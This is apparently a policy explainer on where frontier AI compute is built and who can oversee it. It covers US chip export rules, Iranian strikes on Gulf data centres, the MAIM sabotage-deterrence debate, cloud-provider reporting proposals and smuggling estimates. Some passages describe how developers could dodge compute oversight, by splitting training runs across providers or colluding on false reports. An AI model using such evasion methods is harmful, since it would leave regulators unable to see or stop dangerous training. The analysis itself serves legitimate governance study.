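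The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where approved uses faced few restrictions. Most of the world was in the second tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Buyers without special status in each of these countries would share a national quota equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, although small orders would not count towards it. The third tier contained Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and BIS would normally refuse licences for them.

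The strongest siting requirements applied to large cloud companies. A company headquartered in a first-tier country could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which would let it build in second-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to meet security standards, keep at least 75% of its AI compute in first-tier countries, and place no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

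BIS measured these shares by total processing performance, not by the number of chips. For an American company with one million identical chips, however, the two measures give the same result:

| Location | Share allowed | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All second-tier countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
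| Any one second-tier country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would have to spread its chips across at least four second-tier countries to use its full allowance of 250,000. For every chip it placed in a second-tier country, such as India or a Gulf state, it would need three in the United States or an allied country.

The 50% requirement would probably have changed little at first, since the United States was already receiving most of the world's new AI compute. The 7% limit would have affected large foreign campuses much more. To fill Stargate UAE's first two buildings with 253,000 H100-equivalents, a single American company would have had to own at least 3.6 million worldwide, about a fifth of the global stock in mid-2026.

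The rule left other ways to build such a campus. Several companies could have shared it, each using its own allowance. A company such as G42, based in a second-tier country, could also have applied for a national status that allowed up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by the end of 2027. The rule would have limited and spread out foreign construction without stopping it, if officials could check where the chips were after delivery.

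### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

The Biden administration wanted the most powerful AI systems to be trained in the United States and allied countries. It worried that cheap energy and state money would draw frontier data centres to places where American officials had less control, and that chips sold to third countries would reach China. The AI developer Anthropic supported the administration's chip export rule. In April 2025 it proposed stricter limits on small unlicensed orders and more chips for second-tier countries with strong data-centre security.

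Nvidia opposed the rule and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the need for security standards but objected to quotas for friendly countries. He warned that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China. Several governments of countries in the second tier also complained, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided EU member states.

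Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was then beginning the Gulf visit that produced the Abu Dhabi campus deal.

Both sides had a reasonable point, but they were partly arguing about different risks. Smith's objection was strongest for countries with little history of diversion to China, such as Poland and Switzerland, where quotas annoyed allies more than they protected chips. But security standards alone could not meet the Biden administration's other aim of keeping most frontier compute under American or allied jurisdiction, because even a perfectly secure campus in Abu Dhabi would be under Emirati jurisdiction.

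On the day of the announcement, BIS issued guidance warning companies about Huawei's AI chips, diversion, and chips that might train models for Chinese military or weapons uses. It did not replace the rule with another worldwide system of quotas, but the older licence requirements still applied to countries that raised particular concerns. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, mostly unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026.

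### The American AI Exports Program

On the day he signed the permitting order, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Its purpose is to get other countries to adopt American AI technology instead of Chinese alternatives. Commerce opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work.

Groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. They name the countries or regions they want to sell to and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The Secretary of Commerce selects packages after consulting other departments. Selected groups can receive diplomatic help and federal finance, including loans, loan guarantees and investment, but they must still follow export controls.

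The exports programme works in almost the opposite way to the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, BIS would have capped each company's foreign compute and let the company choose countries within the cap. In the programme, companies suggest the countries and the government helps to pay. The government can influence location by supporting a project in one country and not another, but it has no target for how much compute should stay in the United States.

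A complete package would give American companies at least two of the four points of control over a foreign data centre, the chips and the models. They would have a third if they also ran the site. The package could therefore let Washington keep some influence there even without an export licence for each shipment.

### Directing location or approving deals?

Under present policy, companies and foreign governments mostly propose sites, and American officials decide whether to lease land, grant a licence or offer finance. The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated separately and received different terms. Some general rules remain, such as the country groups and the November 2026 limits on remote access by Chinese companies. These rules govern who receives or uses the chips, but do not cap the share of American companies' compute that can be abroad.

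One part of the AI Diffusion Rule reappeared in the UAE deal. The Emirati pledge to match the UAE's data centres with equal ones in the United States resembles the rule's old requirement to expand at home. However, the pledge applies to only one country and sets a ratio of one unit of compute in the United States for each unit abroad. It is also a political promise, whereas the Diffusion Rule's percentages were conditions companies had to meet to keep their export privileges.

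Negotiating case by case lets officials adjust the terms to each country and ask for something in return, but it also makes the total compute approved abroad easy to overlook. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could hold more than 3 million H100-equivalents if it had the same ratio of chips to power as New Carlisle. Officials could approve several campuses of that size, each for good reasons, without deciding how much frontier compute should be outside the United States.

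## How does the risk of attack change where states build?

A government that hosts a data centre may have to defend it. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Iran's first targets included data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The UAE has since begun revising the design of its 5-gigawatt campus. The strikes are also relevant to a theory, published a year earlier, that the vulnerability of data centres could discourage states from racing to build superintelligent AI.

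### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Late on 2 March, AWS announced that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it (Fortune, 2026). AWS expected a long recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and The Stack reports that fire suppression also caused water damage. Banks and payment services had outages (Kahn, 2026).

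Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a building. AWS, for example, divides each of its regions into availability zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so a customer who keeps copies in two zones can keep running if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

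Bahrain came under attack repeatedly. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports a second disruption there later in March. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes another strike in early April, a day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened American technology companies in the region.

A ceasefire began on 17 June but collapsed in July. On 21 July the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). BTW Media noted that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini and American governments had confirmed the claim, and that the region was already offline. Bloomberg later found damage at two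 sites in satellite images, but could not tell from them how severe it was, according to Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026).

At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September, more than six months into the outage, it said it could not restart its Bahrain sites or one in the UAE, and was still working on two others in the UAE (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Customers permanently lost any data they had kept only at the sites Amazon could not restart. Amazon still intends to replace the damaged infrastructure but has given no date (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

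### The UAE's redesign

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map purportedly showing the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the campus is where the map showed it, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. The Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, says the location was not publicly known, but it was unlikely to stay secret because Epoch AI was already tracking the construction by satellite.

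Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Four of Reuters' six sources said the project would now probably be a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering building some of these underground. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert. Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains, but both are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

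The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling are likely as well.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details against security and resilience standards. This is compatible with the sources' account, in which the first phase continues at the original site with some added protection and later phases go elsewhere. The developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj, though that project may be unrelated to the war. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timing. Nobody has published the number of sites or their locations.

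A state that dispersed its data centres could still train frontier models. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, each could hold about 320,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, three times the number used to train Grok 4. An attacker would need more missiles to disable the whole network, but the UAE would have more places to defend, and the damage to AWS showed that Iran can hit several sites at once. Smaller sites may also be harder for outsiders to find.

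Putting a data centre underground protects its chips better than it protects its ability to keep running. The site still has to release heat outdoors and usually brings in power from elsewhere, so an attacker could shut it down without reaching the chips. The owner would then have to replace chillers or power equipment, which is much cheaper than replacing 100,000 processors.

### What the war does to returns

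Just Security estimates that the war has probably made a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The estimate assumes that the war:

- delays construction by six months;
- raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%;
- adds war insurance that costs 0.5% of capital spending each year.

Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month delay would make the UAE about four months slower than the United States. The delay is especially expensive if the owner has already bought the chips, because six months is about an eighth of the 3.9 years that a leading chip typically spends in frontier training.

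The insurance assumption may be too low. The premium for Stargate UAE's first two buildings would be $38 million a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $7.6 billion for the buildings. An insurer charging that rate would lose money if it had to replace such a site more than once every 200 years on average. After strikes on several data centres in five months, insurers may well charge more.

Missile attacks can also make staffing harder, because workers who came from abroad can leave more easily. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

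Governments that want to reduce their dependence on oil may accept lower returns than a private company would. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that state-backed companies had kept building the Abu Dhabi campus during the war, with measures to protect workers. Saudi Arabia's Humain still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. But the UAE reserved most of its campus for American companies, so it also needs those companies to accept the risk of attack.

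### Could vulnerable data centres prevent a race?

The UAE wants to make its data centres harder to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the world may be safer if the largest AI projects remain easy to attack. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that might give one country dominance.

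The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on its promises of restraint, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed. They could do so because frontier training depends on enormous, hot data centres that are difficult to hide or bury. If every state understands this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

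*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack.

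Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They advise against fortifying the data centres, because moving them underground would be slow and expensive, would still leave them vulnerable, and could convince rivals that the owner was preparing a bid for dominance. They also say states should be open about what their data centres do, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

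### The dispute over MAIM

AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, which they call an intelligence recursion, would justify one. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

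Other states would still have to notice the recursion in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model built relatively cheaply. A state that watches only hardware might miss a breakthrough, or attack a site meant for ordinary cloud services.

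Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that a race for superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. That is a good reason to be more transparent, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any such scheme needs a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

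A visible threat might also fail to change a rival's decision. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state has little reason to stop its programme voluntarily if it would lose the programme to sabotage anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can slow even a determined state, because it must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. The two losses also differ more than Rehman's argument suggests, because a state that stops can use its data centres for other work, while a missile strike could destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment and start a war.

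The risk of war also deters the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression in itself.

The two sides also disagree about how long sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild, move its training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such protection would take a long time and make the project less competitive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. It also expects that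 frontier progress will eventually not require large data centres. MAIM is therefore most plausible while developers still need a few enormous sites.

### How far do the Gulf attacks test the theory?

Iran was fighting a conventional war, not responding to a breakthrough in AI or enforcing a limit on its development. The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas, and it presented the July strike as retaliation for an attack on a nuclear plant. The attacks therefore cannot show whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing to develop AI.

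Drone strikes on AWS sites support the claim that data centres are easy to disable. The strikes put sites out of action for more than six months, and the first strike in Bahrain caused damage without a direct hit. A frontier campus depends even more heavily on uninterrupted power and cooling.

The evidence is less clear on whether an attack would stop a project for long. Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, which fits Wildeford and Delaney's point that computing can move. A developer could also copy its model weights to another data centre. But to continue a frontier training run, it might need 100,000 spare chips in one place, which are much harder to find than space for a bank's database. An attack on a developer's largest cluster could therefore set back a new model by months.

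Before the war, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Iran has since carried out several, but it attacked sites in Bahrain and the UAE during a war that had already begun. Those strikes are therefore a poor guide to how the United States would respond to a peacetime strike on a data centre in Texas.

The UAE's response is a bigger problem for MAIM than the attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors want large data centres to remain exposed, but a government that has just seen drones hit data centres on its territory has good reason to protect the rest. Defences against Iran would also make it harder for another state to sabotage a training run there, and that state could not easily tell whether the UAE had built them to stop Iran or to stop sabotage. An ordinary war can therefore reduce the vulnerability that MAIM relies on, even if nobody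 is trying to win an AI race.

Location could also affect which site a rival attacks. An American-run campus in Abu Dhabi might look like a safer target than one in Texas, because striking it would not hit American soil. That gives the United States a reason to keep its most important training runs at home and use Gulf sites mainly for inference, which a company can move to another country more easily than training if it loses a building.

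## Does hosting a data centre let a state oversee the training done in it?

Hosting a data centre lets a state stop a training run, but it reveals little about what the run is for. Officials can watch a building's electricity use and chip deliveries without the operator's help. They need the operator's records to learn which customer is training a model and on how many chips. Only the developer can show them the purpose of the run, the model and its test results. Most current rules on frontier models therefore apply to developers, wherever they train.

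### What officials and operators can see

Customs officials can count the chips entering a country, and the grid company meters the power a data centre uses. Permits and company registers often name the data centre's owner or main tenant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that large training runs have a distinctive power profile, because they keep consumption high for long periods. This profile is easiest to spot at a site where one tenant is running one job.

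Officials would find it harder to detect a training run from the total power use of a large shared campus. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would draw about 50 megawatts at New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power. If the campus used several hundred megawatts, officials could not tell from the total alone whether it included such a run.

The data centre's operator sees much more than the host state. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud providers already know who pays, how many chips of which type each customer rents, and for how many hours. They also monitor power use and traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working.

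These records are enough to estimate how much compute a customer has used and, in most cases, to tell whether the customer is training a large model. Heim and colleagues expected such training to appear as a steady load on many chips with little internet traffic.

Providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data, and without doing so they cannot confirm which dataset the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. A regulator who wants this information has to ask the developer.

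### Proposals to make cloud providers report

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues proposed similar duties for companies that supply compute, including those that supply it mainly to themselves. For customers large enough to train a frontier model, a provider would:

1. verify the customer's identity and find out who ultimately owns it;
2. ask what the customer intends to do with the chips;
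3. compare that declaration with the customer's actual use;
4. investigate doubtful cases and report suspected violations to the government.

Regulators could also require the provider to suspend a customer that lacked an approval.

The simplest check is to calculate how much training compute a customer's rented chips could have supplied. The result is a rough ceiling, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. A regulator that set its threshold at 60,000 chips would miss some of the runs it wanted to find.

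Automatic classification is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite software that used records from one research cluster to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs in such tests themselves, on a few kinds of machine. Real customers are more varied, and some would disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake results in a false accusation to a regulator.

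A developer could also split a run by training for a month with one provider and then taking the partly trained model to another, so neither provider would see the total compute used. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of use as well as the total. A customer that rents 38,000 H100s stands out in the first week, long before it reaches 10^26 operations.

Later proposals try to combine providers' records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to BIS or to accredited auditors, and share information with one another. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two reports, so the reports would mostly help officials check what had already happened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a faster method, in which providers set up warnings that trigger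 when a customer's accumulated chip-hours reach a given fraction of the legal threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they have not verified.

Privacy is a common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the view that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy law, and doubts that monitoring the content of users' work would be legally or commercially viable at the scale required. The objection is weaker for checks on the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips, particularly if the provider looks only at billing and usage.

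A bigger weakness is that many developers train on their own machines or those of a close partner. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider with a shared interest in rapid progress have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections in such cases.

### Which reporting duties exist now

From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to report large training runs under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters.

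The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A company with a slightly smaller cluster could have completed a reportable training run in about a month without having to report the cluster itself.

The order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. Commerce proposed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. No published federal rule now sets a general requirement for cloud providers to report large training runs. Under the November 2026 export rule, it matters whether a data centre's customers are based in China, but not what they train.

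In the European Union, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, data traffic and how much data they store. Those reports help officials plan for electricity demand, but they don't identify training runs. The Chinese city of Xiamen, with its daily reports on each customer's chip use, comes closest to what Heim and colleagues proposed.

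### Europe and China regulate models that reach the public

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A cluster that needed 90 days to perform 10^26 operations would reach that threshold after nine days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

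These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, even if it trained the model in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The act generally exempts research and development on models that never reach the market, though a model used internally can count as marketed if a company's products in the EU depend on it. The EU therefore has more authority over a model trained in Texas and sold in Paris than over an experimental one trained in Finland.

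Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and requesting corrective measures. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks access is necessary but not enough. Developers still decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that outsiders could compare them across companies.

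Tech Policy Press describes compute as a way to screen for risk, not define it, because a company can structure its training to stay below a threshold and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Additional training that uses little compute can also change what a finished model can do. Officials can use a threshold to decide which developers to question first, but they need test results to judge the danger.

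China's main filing rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials who inspect a service can ask about the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work.

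The Interim Measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very large model in Guizhou for its own research without filing it, while a much smaller public chatbot might need approval. The Chinese government has other ways to question the company, but it would not learn of the training run through the filing system.

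### American rules act on the company

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that Trump would have needed statutory authority to require licences lawfully, either from an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or from a new one passed by Congress.

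The government soon restricted models in other ways. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) described as chaotic. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all users, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

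The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what happens to a developer that refuses. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the export controls on Fable as ad hoc, legally doubtful and lacking due process. In a future dispute, a company with a strong legal case might therefore go to court instead of complying.

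Neither the framework nor the June restrictions depended on where Anthropic or OpenAI had trained their models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also applies to developers, specifically those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to Brookings, a developer must also publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities before releasing it. All these measures focus on release, so a developer could spend months training a model, and begin using it internally, before the federal government had a formal opportunity to examine it.

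### What the bills in Congress would add

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much approval a developer needs:

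| Proposal | Who would check models or developers? | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

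The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating development itself. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before its public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

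Compute is one of the main inputs to AI development, so CAISI could probably limit how much a company used to develop a new model. The limit would have to cover chips in other countries, or the company could avoid it by training abroad. CAISI would then need records from every site, which the developer already has. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all the compute it uses, including the type of work, the model and the data. They concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to cheat, and they recommend additional auditing.

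*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the SAFE AI Act would introduce civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times bigger by then.

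A narrower bill, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A host state can already shut down models by cutting off a data centre's electricity, but the bill would let the government choose which model to stop.

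### The same run in three places

Suppose three developers each train a model with 10^26 operations over 90 days. The first is a Chinese company that rents chips from China Mobile in Inner Mongolia. The second is OpenAI, using Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The third is an American company that is an anchor customer of an EU gigafactory.

| | Inner Mongolia | Abu Dhabi | EU gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
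| Who would know about the run? | The developer; China Mobile could work it out from usage | OpenAI; its American operating partner could work it out | The American customer; the European operator would know the capacity rented and the power used |
| Who could demand information? | Chinese authorities, from both companies | The US government, from the American companies; the UAE, from companies on its territory | The host state, from the operator; the AI Office, if the customer will sell the model in the EU; the US government, from the customer |
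| Who could stop the run? | The developer, China Mobile or Chinese authorities | OpenAI, the operator or the UAE; the US government if it found legal authority | The customer, the operator or the host state |

In Inner Mongolia, the same government has authority over the site, the operator and the developer. It may not know about the training run at first, because the Pengcheng platform appears to show how busy a cluster is but not what is running on it. But officials could ask China Mobile and then the developer. Heim and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist with intelligence work if directed. The US government could do little to stop the run if the chips were Chinese.

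The run in Abu Dhabi would use about 13% of the chips planned for Stargate UAE's first two buildings. Emirati officials might see no obvious change in the campus's power use, and OpenAI and its American partner would hold the records needed to identify the run.

The US government might not know about the run either. OpenAI no longer needs export licences for its Emirati sites, so no licence conditions require it to report. American officials could ask OpenAI to share information voluntarily, or could perhaps compel it to report under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting requirement. Ordering OpenAI to stop would be legally harder. The June export controls restricted foreigners' access to finished models, so they are a weak precedent for halting an American company's training.

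The run would take up most of a large gigafactory's first phase, or about a third of the gigafactory at full size. A European operator would notice a customer that large, but might not learn what the customer was doing. The gigafactory's public governance body could have refused the customer beforehand, but it would have no say over the run.

If the American customer planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission, and the AI Office could demand documents and evaluate the model. The office could ultimately restrict sales but could not switch off the chips. If the customer intended the model only for research or for sale elsewhere, the AI Act might not apply, even though the machines were in Europe. The host state would then have to rely on its ordinary powers over the building and operator.

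The American customer could also face conflicting orders if its home government demanded records that European privacy law prevented it from sharing. Heim and colleagues suggest that allies avoid such conflicts by having the provider report to the government of the customer's country, which would share some information with its partner. In this case the reports would go to the American government, and the European host would depend on what American officials chose to pass on.

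### Is location or the developer more important?

Location matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. A host state can cut the power even if the developer ignores its requests, has no local office and is protected by another government. It can also seize the machines, which may contain the model's weights, although encryption could make the weights unusable. No foreign state can do either without a cyberattack or a military strike.

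By inspecting a data centre, officials can check a developer's own reports. They can count chips, trace cables and compare the site's power use with what the company has told them. Inspection is especially useful when the developer owns the data centre, because no independent cloud provider can then contradict its account. In China, a state-owned operator can also give officials the usage records without waiting for a court order.

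These powers are hard to use precisely. Cutting off electricity to a shared campus stops every customer's work, including services that hospitals or banks may need, so a host would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. The UAE would also risk its future supply of American chips if it shut down an American company's training run, and the developer might resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy of the model.

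A state's authority over a developer extends to all the developer's sites, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models showed. A regulator can also require the developer to explain why it is training a model, provide test results and fix a problem before release. Some of the most important changes to a model happen in later training that uses little compute, possibly in another country. The state that hosted the original training run would have no reason to know about them.

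For routine oversight, control over the developer is more useful than physical control of the data centre. Officials need to know that a run is dangerous before they can sensibly decide to stop it, and that information comes mostly from the developer. Physical control is a strong last resort, and it makes requests for information harder to ignore. The United States and China have both kinds of control over their own developers at home. The UAE has mainly physical control at Stargate UAE, while the EU has legal authority over foreign developers only as long as they want to sell there.

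A host state can reduce its disadvantage by putting conditions in the lease or permit, as Biden planned to do on federal land. It could require the operator to report large training runs and the developer to share test results. A developer with other sites available might refuse, so a small country would have more success if its neighbours asked for the same terms.

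## Are export controls easier to enforce when chips go to a few large sites?

A few large, named data centres should be easier to audit than hundreds of small buyers. If each buyer took 250 chips, American officials would have to check 400 buyers to account for 100,000 chips, but they could count the same number at one campus. This is a reasonable argument for approving a project like Stargate UAE instead of many scattered sales. However, export controls can fail in three ways, and concentrating chips clearly helps with only one of them.

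| Failure | What happens | Effect of using a few large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Someone moves chips to a country or user that Washington has not approved | Helps, because inspectors can compare the chips on site with export records |
| Remote access | The chips stay in place, but a restricted company uses them over a network | Mixed, because there are fewer operators to question but a count of the chips finds nothing wrong |
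| Change of policy | The host government seizes the chips or admits a restricted user | Hurts, because one decision affects more chips |

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

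Epoch AI combined two estimates. For one, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

Estimates of the total number of diverted chips depend most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. At that rate, 100,000 detected chips would imply 400,000 in total. The total would be one million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

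The other estimate is based on the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added chips that bypass these sellers and reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

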